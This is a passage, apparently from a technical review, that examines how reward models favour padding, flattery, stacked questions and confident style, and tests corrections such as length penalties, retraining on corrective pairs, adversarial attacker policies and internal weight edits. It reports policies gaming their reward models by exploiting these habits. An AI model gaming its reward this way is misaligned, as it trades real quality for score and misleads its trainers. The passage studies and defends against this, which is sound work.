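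| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief explanation | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Brief explanation | 200 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Detailed explanation | 300 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Detailed explanation | 400 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The best-fit line through the four original scores rises by 1 point per hundred tokens, and subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero. But most of that slope came from the difference between the prompts. For either prompt, the longer answer used to score 0.2 points higher and now scores 0.8 points lower, so the bias has reversed and is four times as large.

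The opposite can happen with mathematics if harder problems get longer answers and lower scores. If the answers to the second prompt had scored 2.6 points lower than those to the first, instead of 2.4 higher, the line would slope downwards. Subtracting the line would then add a point per hundred tokens, increasing the longer answer's lead from 0.2 to 1.2. This may be why the corrected reward models favoured longer answers on GSM8K.

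The effect on the chosen answers was mixed and mostly small. On AlpacaEval, the corrected choices did slightly worse than the original ones for two reward models, slightly better for two and about the same for one. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy with the Allen Institute model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Huang and colleagues reported gains from training larger policies on different prompts, so these results do not contradict theirs. The re-test also used the method's default strength, which users can adjust.

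### What thirty published corrections left unmeasured

None of the 30 corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to establish success, but the gaps differed.

True reward fell in five works. Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. On one dataset this barely reduced the reward model's reliance on length, and a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to the standard one only 44% of the time. Park and colleagues (2024) trained a policy directly on comparisons with an added length penalty, and in one setting its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Bu and colleagues (2025) tested length balancing again, and the resulting policy lost to the uncorrected one more often than it won. The other two failures, for the calibration and for the internal edit by Fein and colleagues, appeared only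 in the re-test. None of the five works measured whether the policy had picked up other flaws.

The other twelve studies reported better policies but too little about side effects. Nine of them tracked no other feature of the policy's answers, two tracked length, and one tracked length and refusals. For example, a method called ODIN trains separate outputs for length and quality, then discards the length output. Its policies beat uncorrected ones at equal length, but its developers did not check whether they had also become more confident or more flattering.

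Of the thirteen studies that did not isolate the effect on true reward, some trained no policy and reported only benchmark scores for the reward model. Others compared policies that differed in more than the correction. One study showed that subtracting a sycophancy score made answers less flattering, but did not measure answer quality.

None of the 30 measured the policy's expressed confidence, so none could have detected the change that Lamparth and colleagues found in their own run.

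## Retraining a reward model on corrective data

Retraining changes the reward model's weights, whereas a length penalty does not. If developers add enough pairs in which the flawed answer is rejected, the reward model might stop rewarding the flaw, and training would no longer reinforce it in a policy. Baldo and colleagues tested this with flaws that a policy had already exploited.

### How Dynalize finds exploited habits

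The Dynalize system looks for exploits while the policy is training. In the main experiment, the policy writes a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists. At each step, the policy writes 16 replies to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads a sample of 32 replies, each with its score and a label showing whether it scored above the average for its prompt. The proposer looks for bad habits in the above-average replies, which training reinforces. If a habit appears in replies to at least two prompts, the proposer writes a description of it that can be checked against a single reply.

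A smaller model, the judge, then checks every new reply against all the descriptions in force, and the policy trains on:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the reply)

Dynalize adds at most one habit at a time and drops a habit once no sampled reply shows it. The reward model doesn't change.

The team used MindEval as a stand-in for true quality. In this benchmark, one model plays the patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. Without penalties, the policy's rating peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while its reward kept rising. With penalties, the rating peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. By the end of the unpenalised run, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits Dynalize had listed, and about 60% opened with "Okay".

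### The retraining test

To repair the reward model, a developer would need the list of habits and the replies that showed them. For each prompt, Baldo and colleagues paired two replies. The preferred reply showed none of the 20 habits and had scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, while the other showed at least one habit. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model on the combined set.

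Accuracy on the test set rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The team then trained a policy on the new reward model alone. Again, the reward kept rising while the MindEval score rose at first and then fell.

The accuracy figures suggest that retraining did no general damage, but they are weak evidence of how the new model scores stacked questions and needless lectures. If these habits decide which response is better in only a few test pairs, the new model could score them very differently from the old one and still get almost the same accuracy.

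How the team chose the preferred replies may also have limited the repair. Requiring a high score from the original reward model helps keep out poor replies but also passes on that model's other biases. If the original model rewarded a habit not among the 20, the preferred replies would tend to show it, and the new pairs would reinforce it.

### Which habits came back

Dynalize also ran with the new reward model and listed 15 habits. Baldo and colleagues describe these as mostly different from the first 20, but the full descriptions in the paper's appendix overlap more than that suggests. Four habits are clearly on both lists:

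| Habit | Entries in the first list | Entries in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Asking several questions in one reply | 1 | 2 |
| Restating the patient's words at length | 2 | 2 |
| Lecturing on the clinical rationale | 5 | 1 |
| Offering a menu of options to choose from | 1 | 1 |
| Related to an entry in the other list, but not the same | 3 | 5 |
| No counterpart in the other list | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

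One entry, "Stacked multi-part questions", has the same title on both lists. Related entries are harder to sort. For example, the first list includes telling patients what they have realised before they say so, and the second includes reading too much into what they said. The four new habits are curt sign-offs such as "Night.", generic closing lines, abstract questions, and asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it.

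The overlap between the two lists suggests that the new reward model still favoured some habits that the added pairs had marked down, and that the policy also found new ones to exploit. If retraining had removed all the targeted preferences, the second list should have contained only new habits. For the four returning habits, the result is closer to concealment than removal, because the accuracy test did not detect them but they reappeared once a policy trained on the model.

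This evidence has weaknesses. The proposer's instructions describe "stacking multiple questions" and padding as typical exploits, so it may report them whatever the reward model favours. The policy may also have had some of these habits before reinforcement learning began. A list shows that a habit occurred in high-scoring replies, but not how much the reward model favoured it. A more direct test would use both reward models to score matched replies with and without each habit. That could show whether retraining weakened a preference, reversed it or left it unchanged.

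Eight habits disappeared from the list, including hedging, reassurance and overuse of dashes. Retraining may have removed those preferences, but the proposer receives only a small sample of replies, so a habit's absence from the list is weak evidence that the preference is gone.

The curt sign-offs may be a side effect of the repair. Most of the original 20 habits make a reply longer, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter on average. The new reward model may have learned to reward short replies too highly, much as the curated models that Fein and colleagues tested came to penalise long correct answers.

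### Leanings inherited from the base model

Some preferences may persist because they did not come from the comparisons. Developers build a reward model from a language model, called the base model, that already has tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces one such tendency through reward-model training.

The researchers used exhaustive token search. In this method, the reward model is given a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in its vocabulary as if it were the whole answer, and the tokens are then ranked by score. Because the method tries every one-token answer, it can find a preference that a sample of typical answers would miss. Earlier work applied it to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's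 Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as success and ability) and communion (relationships, such as love and friendship). For the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. For the negative questions, the pattern reversed.

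The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a moderate effect with a lot of overlap. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

The base models already showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any instruction training. When the team used the implicit reward formula to compare instruction-trained Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" ranked above "Love" for Llama in all 21 pairings.

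### How much data it takes to narrow the gap

The ten public models differed in their training data and methods as well as their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both, and repeated the token search every 1,000 training steps.

During training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". But both sets of rankings levelled off about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

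The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data narrowed the gap, and the source of the data made little difference. Mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. But a reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, leaned even more strongly towards communion than Gemma's, and 106,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. On the Skywork data, Qwen's gap did not narrow during training.

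Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers trained them with a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the base model's preferences. So this result doesn't show that ordinary training on that much data would fail to remove them.

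None of this training data targeted the leaning. General comparisons may seldom depend on whether an answer favours freedom or love, and training does little to change a preference that rarely affects which answer wins. Pairs that did target the leaning might close the gap with far less data, though Christian and colleagues leave targeted corrections to future work. The figure of 100,000 is therefore not a standard for judging whether Dynalize's 15,000 targeted pairs, which concerned different preferences, were enough.

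A closed gap would not prove removal either, because the two reward models could agree while both favour communion. The study has no correct ranking to compare them with, since a preference for "Love" over "Freedom", unlike a preference for padding, is not obviously an error. It also measured one-word answers and did not train policies on the reward models, so it does not show how much the preference would affect longer replies.

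### Writing counterexamples to known biases

Other methods target a reward model's errors by generating examples of them. The simplest starts with known biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) kept the preferred answer in each pair and rewrote the rejected one to add a bias such as jargon or vagueness. Further training on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones substantially reduced the reward model's skew on all five biases tested. These results are for the reward model, not for a policy trained on it.

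Because this design always adds the unwanted feature to the losing answer, the reward model can learn to penalise the feature everywhere, which would reverse the preference instead of removing it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labelled as ties. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. If only one answer has bullet points, the tie teaches the model that bullet points should not affect the score when both answers are irrelevant. This is closer to training the model to ignore the feature, although it does not directly test whether bullet points affect the score when both answers are relevant.

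*RewardExplainer* looks for biases without needing a list of them in advance. It trains a language model to suggest why one answer outscored another, then tests each suggestion by editing both answers. If the suggestion is "uses polished language", the system makes the lower-scoring answer more polished and the higher-scoring one less so. The suggestion gains support if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Fifty pairs scored by one reward model yielded six suspected biases, including padding, repeating the user's context and sounding decisive. The researchers then added these features to rejected answers and retrained three reward models.

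They also trained each model on an equal amount of general comparison data, which shows how much of the gain comes from more training of any kind. The table gives scores on two benchmarks for resistance to biases:

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 8B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, Llama 8B | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
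| RM-Mistral 7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, general data accounted for at least 60% of the improvement in every model. On JudgeBiasBench, targeted data mattered much more for the two models with the most room to improve. Skywork gained little from either kind of data, and its score on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5 to 77.1 after targeted training.

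Correcting one of the six suspected biases could also relocate the problem. The researchers treated precise statements of uncertainty as a trick that makes answers look credible, and added them to rejected answers. Invented precision is a flaw, but a reward model could learn from these pairs to penalise honest uncertainty too. A policy trained on it might then become overconfident, as happened with the length penalty, but the benchmark scores cannot show whether it would.

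### Searching for errors with the reward model itself

The next two methods use the reward model to find its own errors, and both go on to train policies. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which builds misleading answers one token at a time. To make a good answer with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy that tends to write good answers. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and favours those that the reward model scores lowest. To make a bad answer with a high score, it uses a policy trained on flipped preferences and favours the tokens that the reward model scores highest. REFORM then adds the answers that the reward model ranks wrongly to the training data.

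The team did this for only 5% of the original pairs. The new reward models were more robust on average when another language model added padding, repetition or misspellings to test answers, but slightly less robust to changes in capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one safety dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

Pathmanathan and Huang then used the new reward model for best-of-16 selection and two kinds of policy training. In each case, the answers were slightly less harmful than with the original reward model and about as readable. Diversity rose or fell slightly, depending on the measure. But the reinforcement-learning run used early stopping, so it does not show whether the policy would have exploited the new reward model under longer training. In the Dynalize test, the benchmark score also rose before it fell.

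Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched more aggressively. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a policy that writes bad answers with high scores. When an answer beats the average ordinary answer on the target reward model, the attacker receives:

attacker's reward = target model's score − λ × second model's score

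Here λ is usually above 1, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second reward model scores very low. The attacker found different flaws in different models. One model rewarded answers that only repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of long text, and a third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of the sampled cases, depending on the model.

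The team added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected responses, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way. In a simulated version with a known true reward, the best policy improved only slightly, so the main benefit was longer training before quality fell.

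The failed attack is some evidence of removal, because the attacker could search beyond a fixed test set. But it could find only errors on which the two reward models disagreed, so it would gain nothing by exposing a preference for padding if both models shared it. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar. The whole process took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

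*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained on the resulting reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference any further.

### Retraining after every policy

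Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model once, and the next policy found flaws that the new pairs had not covered. Developers can instead retrain repeatedly, collecting new comparisons from each new policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could compare each policy's score with a known true reward. The policies and the reward models used to train them were very small, with at most 410 million parameters.

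Retraining helped most when the team kept the comparisons from every earlier round. The gap between the learned and true rewards shrank, and policies no longer collapsed when they moved far from their starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation (rising reward without rising quality) remained after the fourth in every variant the team tried. The team used the true reward to compare whole answers, whereas Dynalize's pairs were based on a list of habits and the old reward model's scores. Real developers would have to pay people for those judgements, and people can miss the same flaws the reward model misses.

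Restarting each new policy from the original model was the most reliable approach. A policy trained further from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though restarted policies improved each round with data collected in the same way. Its answers had become too uniform for further training to change them much. Starting partway between the original and the latest policy worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

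## Editing a reward model's internals

Retraining can change any part of a reward model, including parts that worked well. An internal edit is narrower. The developer finds where a feature such as length enters the score calculation and cancels its effect there, usually with at most a few hundred examples and no further training. If the feature can then no longer affect the score, the preference has been removed more fully than by subtracting points afterwards. But a feature can affect the score through several paths, and the developer cancels only the ones they find.

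### The reward head

A typical reward model computes its score in two stages. A language model processes the prompt and the response, and its last layer produces a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. The reward head, the small extra layer mentioned earlier, then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If a feature corresponds to a direction p (a list with as many numbers as h, scaled to length 1), that direction contributes (w · p)(p · h) to the score. This is the head's weight on the direction times the amount of the direction in the response.

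Fein and colleagues computed p for length from pairs of short and long solutions to school mathematics problems. They collected correct solutions averaging 171 words and had a language model rewrite them to an average of 477 words. They then subtracted the average h over the short versions from the average over the long versions and scaled the difference to a norm of 1. To cancel the feature, they replaced h with h − (p · h)p, which is h without its component along p.

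For example, let w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1), p = (1, 0) and b = 0. The original score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Removing p from h leaves (0, 1), which scores 4. Removing p from w instead leaves (0, 4), which also gives the original h a score of 4. The two edits always give the same score because each subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from the original.

Editing w changes no activations, so the network still computes length and h still contains it. The edit only stops that direction from affecting the score. Editing h at the last layer produces the same scores, so the two edits are equivalent for a policy trained on them. The difference would matter to a developer who reused the network, for instance by fitting a new head to it.

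### What the arithmetic guarantees

After the edit, the head gives no weight to p, the average difference between the long and short versions. The average score gap between long and short versions is therefore exactly zero on the pairs used to find p. As with subtracting a fitted length trend, the correction cannot fail a test that measures this average gap on those same pairs.

Individual pairs can still have score gaps after the edit. Suppose that lengthening an answer to a history question shifts h by (2, 1), and lengthening an answer to a cooking question shifts it by (2, −1). The average shift is (2, 0), so p is (1, 0). With w = (3, 4), the head originally added 10 points for the longer history answer and 2 for the longer cooking answer. After the edit, it adds 4 points for the longer history answer and subtracts 4 for the longer cooking answer. The average bias is zero, but a policy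 could still raise its reward by padding its history answers.

### Removing length from five reward models

Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length. A model with no length bias should do equally well whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
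|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

The edit removed most of the penalty on verbose solutions in three of the four newer models. The improvement for the Skywork Llama model was too small to distinguish from noise. DeBERTa's accuracy on concise solutions was no better than guessing, so its higher accuracy on verbose ones came from its preference for length. That advantage disappeared with the edit.

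The team then applied the same directions to RewardBench2, which covers general prompts. For DeBERTa, the correlation between length and score across all responses fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the four newer models it rose slightly, most for the Allen Institute model, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues see this rise as the intended effect, because the edit removes a penalty on long answers. But on general prompts these four models already gave longer answers higher scores before the edit, perhaps because the longer answers were better. If a model penalises length in mathematics and rewards it elsewhere, removing the penalty everywhere may correct one bias and strengthen the other.

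For a test closer to policy training, the team found new directions by contrasting the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts. They then used the edited reward models to choose among 64 answers to other prompts. The average strength of the correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, compared with 0.12 after the length calibration by Huang and colleagues. The table also shows how often a judge preferred the edited model's choices to the original model's, after adjusting for length. The last two columns come from a similar test on GSM8K, using directions found from mathematics answers.

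| Reward model | Length correlation after edit | Win rate over original choices | GSM8K accuracy, before | GSM8K accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 65.7% |

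Judged quality rose for four of the five models, though only DeBERTa improved by more than two points. DeBERTa also accounts for all of the average gain on GSM8K. The Allen Institute model had only a slight preference for shorter answers, and its choices got worse when the edit removed that preference. Either the preference was useful or the edit also removed something else.

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections on five reward models and found that checks on an audit distribution can hide a correction's failures. The edit still had a higher average win rate than the length calibration (51.1% vs. 49.7%).

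An edit can also change the scale of the scores. Removing a direction for uncertainty reduced one Skywork model's average score gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. Unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards, this weakens optimisation about as much as multiplying β by four.

### Features that share a direction with something useful

Reward models tend to penalise hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the five models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After they removed the direction that separates hedged from direct answers, hedging changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The effect also appeared on RewardBench2. When the edit changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain (3.3 out of 10,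 compared with 2.4).

Bias involving statements of confidence was harder to correct, because some reward models favoured these statements more when the answer was right. The team appended a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured how well the model's preferred rating correlated with correctness. Removing the directions for these ratings raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model, because full removal took away useful information along with the bias. Removing only half of each component kept the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

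The method worked poorly on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models had answered correctly on their own, the models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues found a direction separating agreement with the user's suggestion from disagreement and removed it. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, the Skywork Qwen 8B model then accepted wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But it also accepted right suggestions less often on questions it had answered wrongly on its own, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute model on mathematics, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while acceptance of right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

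Agreement with a mistaken user and agreement with a correct one appear to lie along much the same direction. A developer wants to remove only agreement with mistaken users, but telling the two apart requires knowing the correct answer. The edit may have removed agreement quite effectively without removing the flaw, because the flaw is agreeing when the user is wrong.

### How many directions carry a bias

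Researchers met a similar problem in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. One early correction found a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original bias towards each gender and used a clustering algorithm to split their corrected versions into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to words such as "receptionist". The correction removed the bias according to the measure that defined it, but left most of the pattern recoverable.

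Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this on what remains until new classifiers do no better than guessing. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, achieves this in one calculation. It changes the activations as little as possible on average while ensuring that no linear classifier can use them to predict the feature better than a classifier that ignores them. The guarantee holds only for the data used in the calculation, and it does not cover nonlinear classifiers, which later layers of a network can resemble.

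Fein and colleagues ran one round of the iterative method on the last layer of their reward models. The table shows the range of classifier scores (AUROC) across the five models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the classifier had to detect | Before removal | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise answer | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Place of the answer in a list of options | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
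| Hedged or direct answer | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a right user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing style of a particular language model | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

One direction carries nearly all the linear information about hedging and about the answer's place in a list. Length needs more than one direction in some models. In the smallest Skywork model, a new classifier for length still scored 0.77 after the team removed one direction. The team didn't remove any more, so we don't know how many it would take. For sycophancy, there was often little to remove, which supports the idea that the two kinds of agreement share a direction.

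Fein and colleagues also use these results to separate biases that a linear edit can fix from those it cannot, and they put writing style in the second group. The scores alone do not support such a clean split. Style in the Allen Institute model fell from 0.66 to 0.54, almost as much as list position in DeBERTa, which fell from 0.65 to 0.52.

These classifiers measure whether information about a feature is present, not whether it affects the score. If the head gives no weight to the remaining trace of length, the preference would be gone. But a trace too weak to detect easily could still affect the score if the head gives it a large weight.

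### Edits that overshoot

Because the head is a single list of weights, a developer can reverse its weight on a direction as well as cancel it. Replacing the weights w with w − α(w · p)p, where p is the direction and α is the strength of the edit, multiplies the head's weight on p by (1 − α). At α = 1 that weight is zero. Above 1 it changes sign, so the head penalises what it used to reward.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made edits of this kind to eight reward models. The team built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in which one answer is good and the other has a specific flaw. For the pairs on law, policy and compliance, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added a flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure similar. For each reward model, the team chose the three or four flaws it handled worst, with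 roughly 20 training pairs for each. They kept only the pairs where the model preferred the flawed answer, averaged the differences in h, and reduced the head's weight on the resulting directions at once.

On test pairs with the targeted flaws, the eight reward models chose the good answer 62% of the time on average before the edit and 86% after it. Retraining on the same pairs mixed with ordinary comparisons reached only 70%. On the other flaws, accuracy rose for five models and fell by less than 2 points for three. Removing a general direction for style and polish did not help on average, so the improvement did not come from correcting a simple preference for polished text.

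The selected strengths ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. A strength of 1 would cancel the preference, so all eight edits reversed it. At 2.50, RM-Mistral's head penalised the targeted directions 1.5 times as strongly as it had rewarded them. Penalising a fake authority may be reasonable, because it is a real fault. But the directions also overlapped with style and polish (their average cosine similarity was 0.40, where 1 means the same direction), and a penalty on polish would be a new bias.

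*BiasReducer* edits the head for seven named attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. It trains an encoder on differences in h so that one output tracks each attribute, then finds the direction in h that varies most closely with that output. At full strength, the edited score has no linear correlation with the encoder's output on the data used to find the direction. The method uses the strength that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than 2 points. This strength can exceed 1. For each new set of responses, the method ranks the attributes by their influence on the scores and combines up to four edits.

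Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The largest gain came on a set of 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. RM-Mistral's accuracy on this set rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. However, a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this set, so a higher score could mean that the preference for longer answers had weakened or reversed.

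RM-Bench can distinguish indifference to style from a reversed style preference. It pairs correct and incorrect answers in three splits: the correct answer has the richer style in Easy, the styles match in Normal, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in Hard. A model indifferent to style should score about the same on all three. *BiasReducer*'s 8.3-point gain is on the Hard split alone, where a reversed preference would also raise the score.

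*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows why the other splits matter. The paper applies Huang and colleagues' length calibration to the reward model FsfairX. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, but accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the Easy split and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the Hard split. The calibration had turned a strong preference for richly styled answers into a preference for plain ones.

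### Editing earlier layers

Edits at the last layer leave the rest of the network's computation unchanged. An edit to an earlier layer also changes what later layers receive, which could stop them from combining a feature with others before it reaches the head. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried editing earlier layers to target Markdown formatting, such as bold text and bullet points. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared 500 answers with and without Markdown and picked the ten features that responded to it most strongly and consistently. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set those features to zero in the first ten layers and passed on the reconstructed activations.

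Average accuracy across six reward models fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on the Easy split and from 74.2% to 73.1% on the Normal split, and rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on the Hard split. A weaker preference should produce this pattern, but the preference was far from removed, since the gap between Easy and Hard shrank only from 42 points to about 30. RM-Bench's style differences include length as well as Markdown, so some of the remaining gap may come from features the edit did not target.

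Different reward models use the same features differently. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features found in a Skywork model and removed them from a model called Tulu, Tulu's accuracy was 54.2% on the Easy split and 62.3% on the Hard split. The removal reversed Tulu's style preference and lowered its accuracy on the Normal split by 10 points. Removing features chosen for Tulu itself had neither effect.

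Fein and colleagues edited reward models without sparse features and lost little accuracy. They removed only as much of a direction as each answer's activations contained. Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations reduced most models to near-random accuracy. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer's activations, whether or not the answer used Markdown, so their result does not show that every edit without sparse features would do as badly.

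Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons instead. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. When scoring a new answer, they fixed those neurons at their median values, so the neurons could no longer make one answer score differently from another. The neurons were mostly in early layers and made up less than 2% of the total. The effect on RM-Bench was small. Accuracy on the Hard split rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model but fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other, FsfairX.

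Both methods intervene each time the reward model runs and leave its weights unchanged. If someone runs the model without the intervention, the original preferences return in full.

### Policies trained on edited reward models

Two of these five methods have results for policies trained on the edited scores.

| Method | Where the edit acts | What it changes | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Last-layer activations | One or more directions per bias | None, but best-of-64 selection |
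| Liu and colleagues | Reward head | Directions for three or four flaws | None |
| *BiasReducer* | Reward head | Directions for up to four attributes | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) |
| Sun and colleagues | First ten layers | Ten sparse features | None |
| Shinoda and colleagues | Neurons, mostly in early layers | Under 2% of neurons | Direct training on preferences the edited model chose |

The *BiasReducer* team trained two policies against the original RM-Mistral and two against the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the answers.

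| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

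The edit prevented most of the growth in padding for Qwen and all of it for Llama, without lowering judged quality. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because training could have led the policies to answers that the edit had missed. However, the test covered only one reward model and one judge, and it did not measure factual accuracy or stated confidence, which deteriorated under the length penalty.

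The Llama policy's answers also became shorter and less padded than they were before training. A reward that did not depend on padding would not have directly encouraged this change. The edited reward may therefore have favoured brevity, or something that goes with it, which again suggests that the edit reversed the preference for padding as much as it suggests that the edit removed it.

Shinoda and colleagues used original and edited reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama and Gemma policies on those choices. Editing the reward models raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points across all four combinations of policy and reward model. But average answer length changed by less than 3%, and every policy still wrote longer answers than it had before training. If the extra length was padding, the reward models'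 preference for it persisted through parts of the models other than the edited neurons. But some of the length may have been useful detail, which would leave less to correct. The win rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they already adjust for length.

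## OpenAI's models and the word "goblin"

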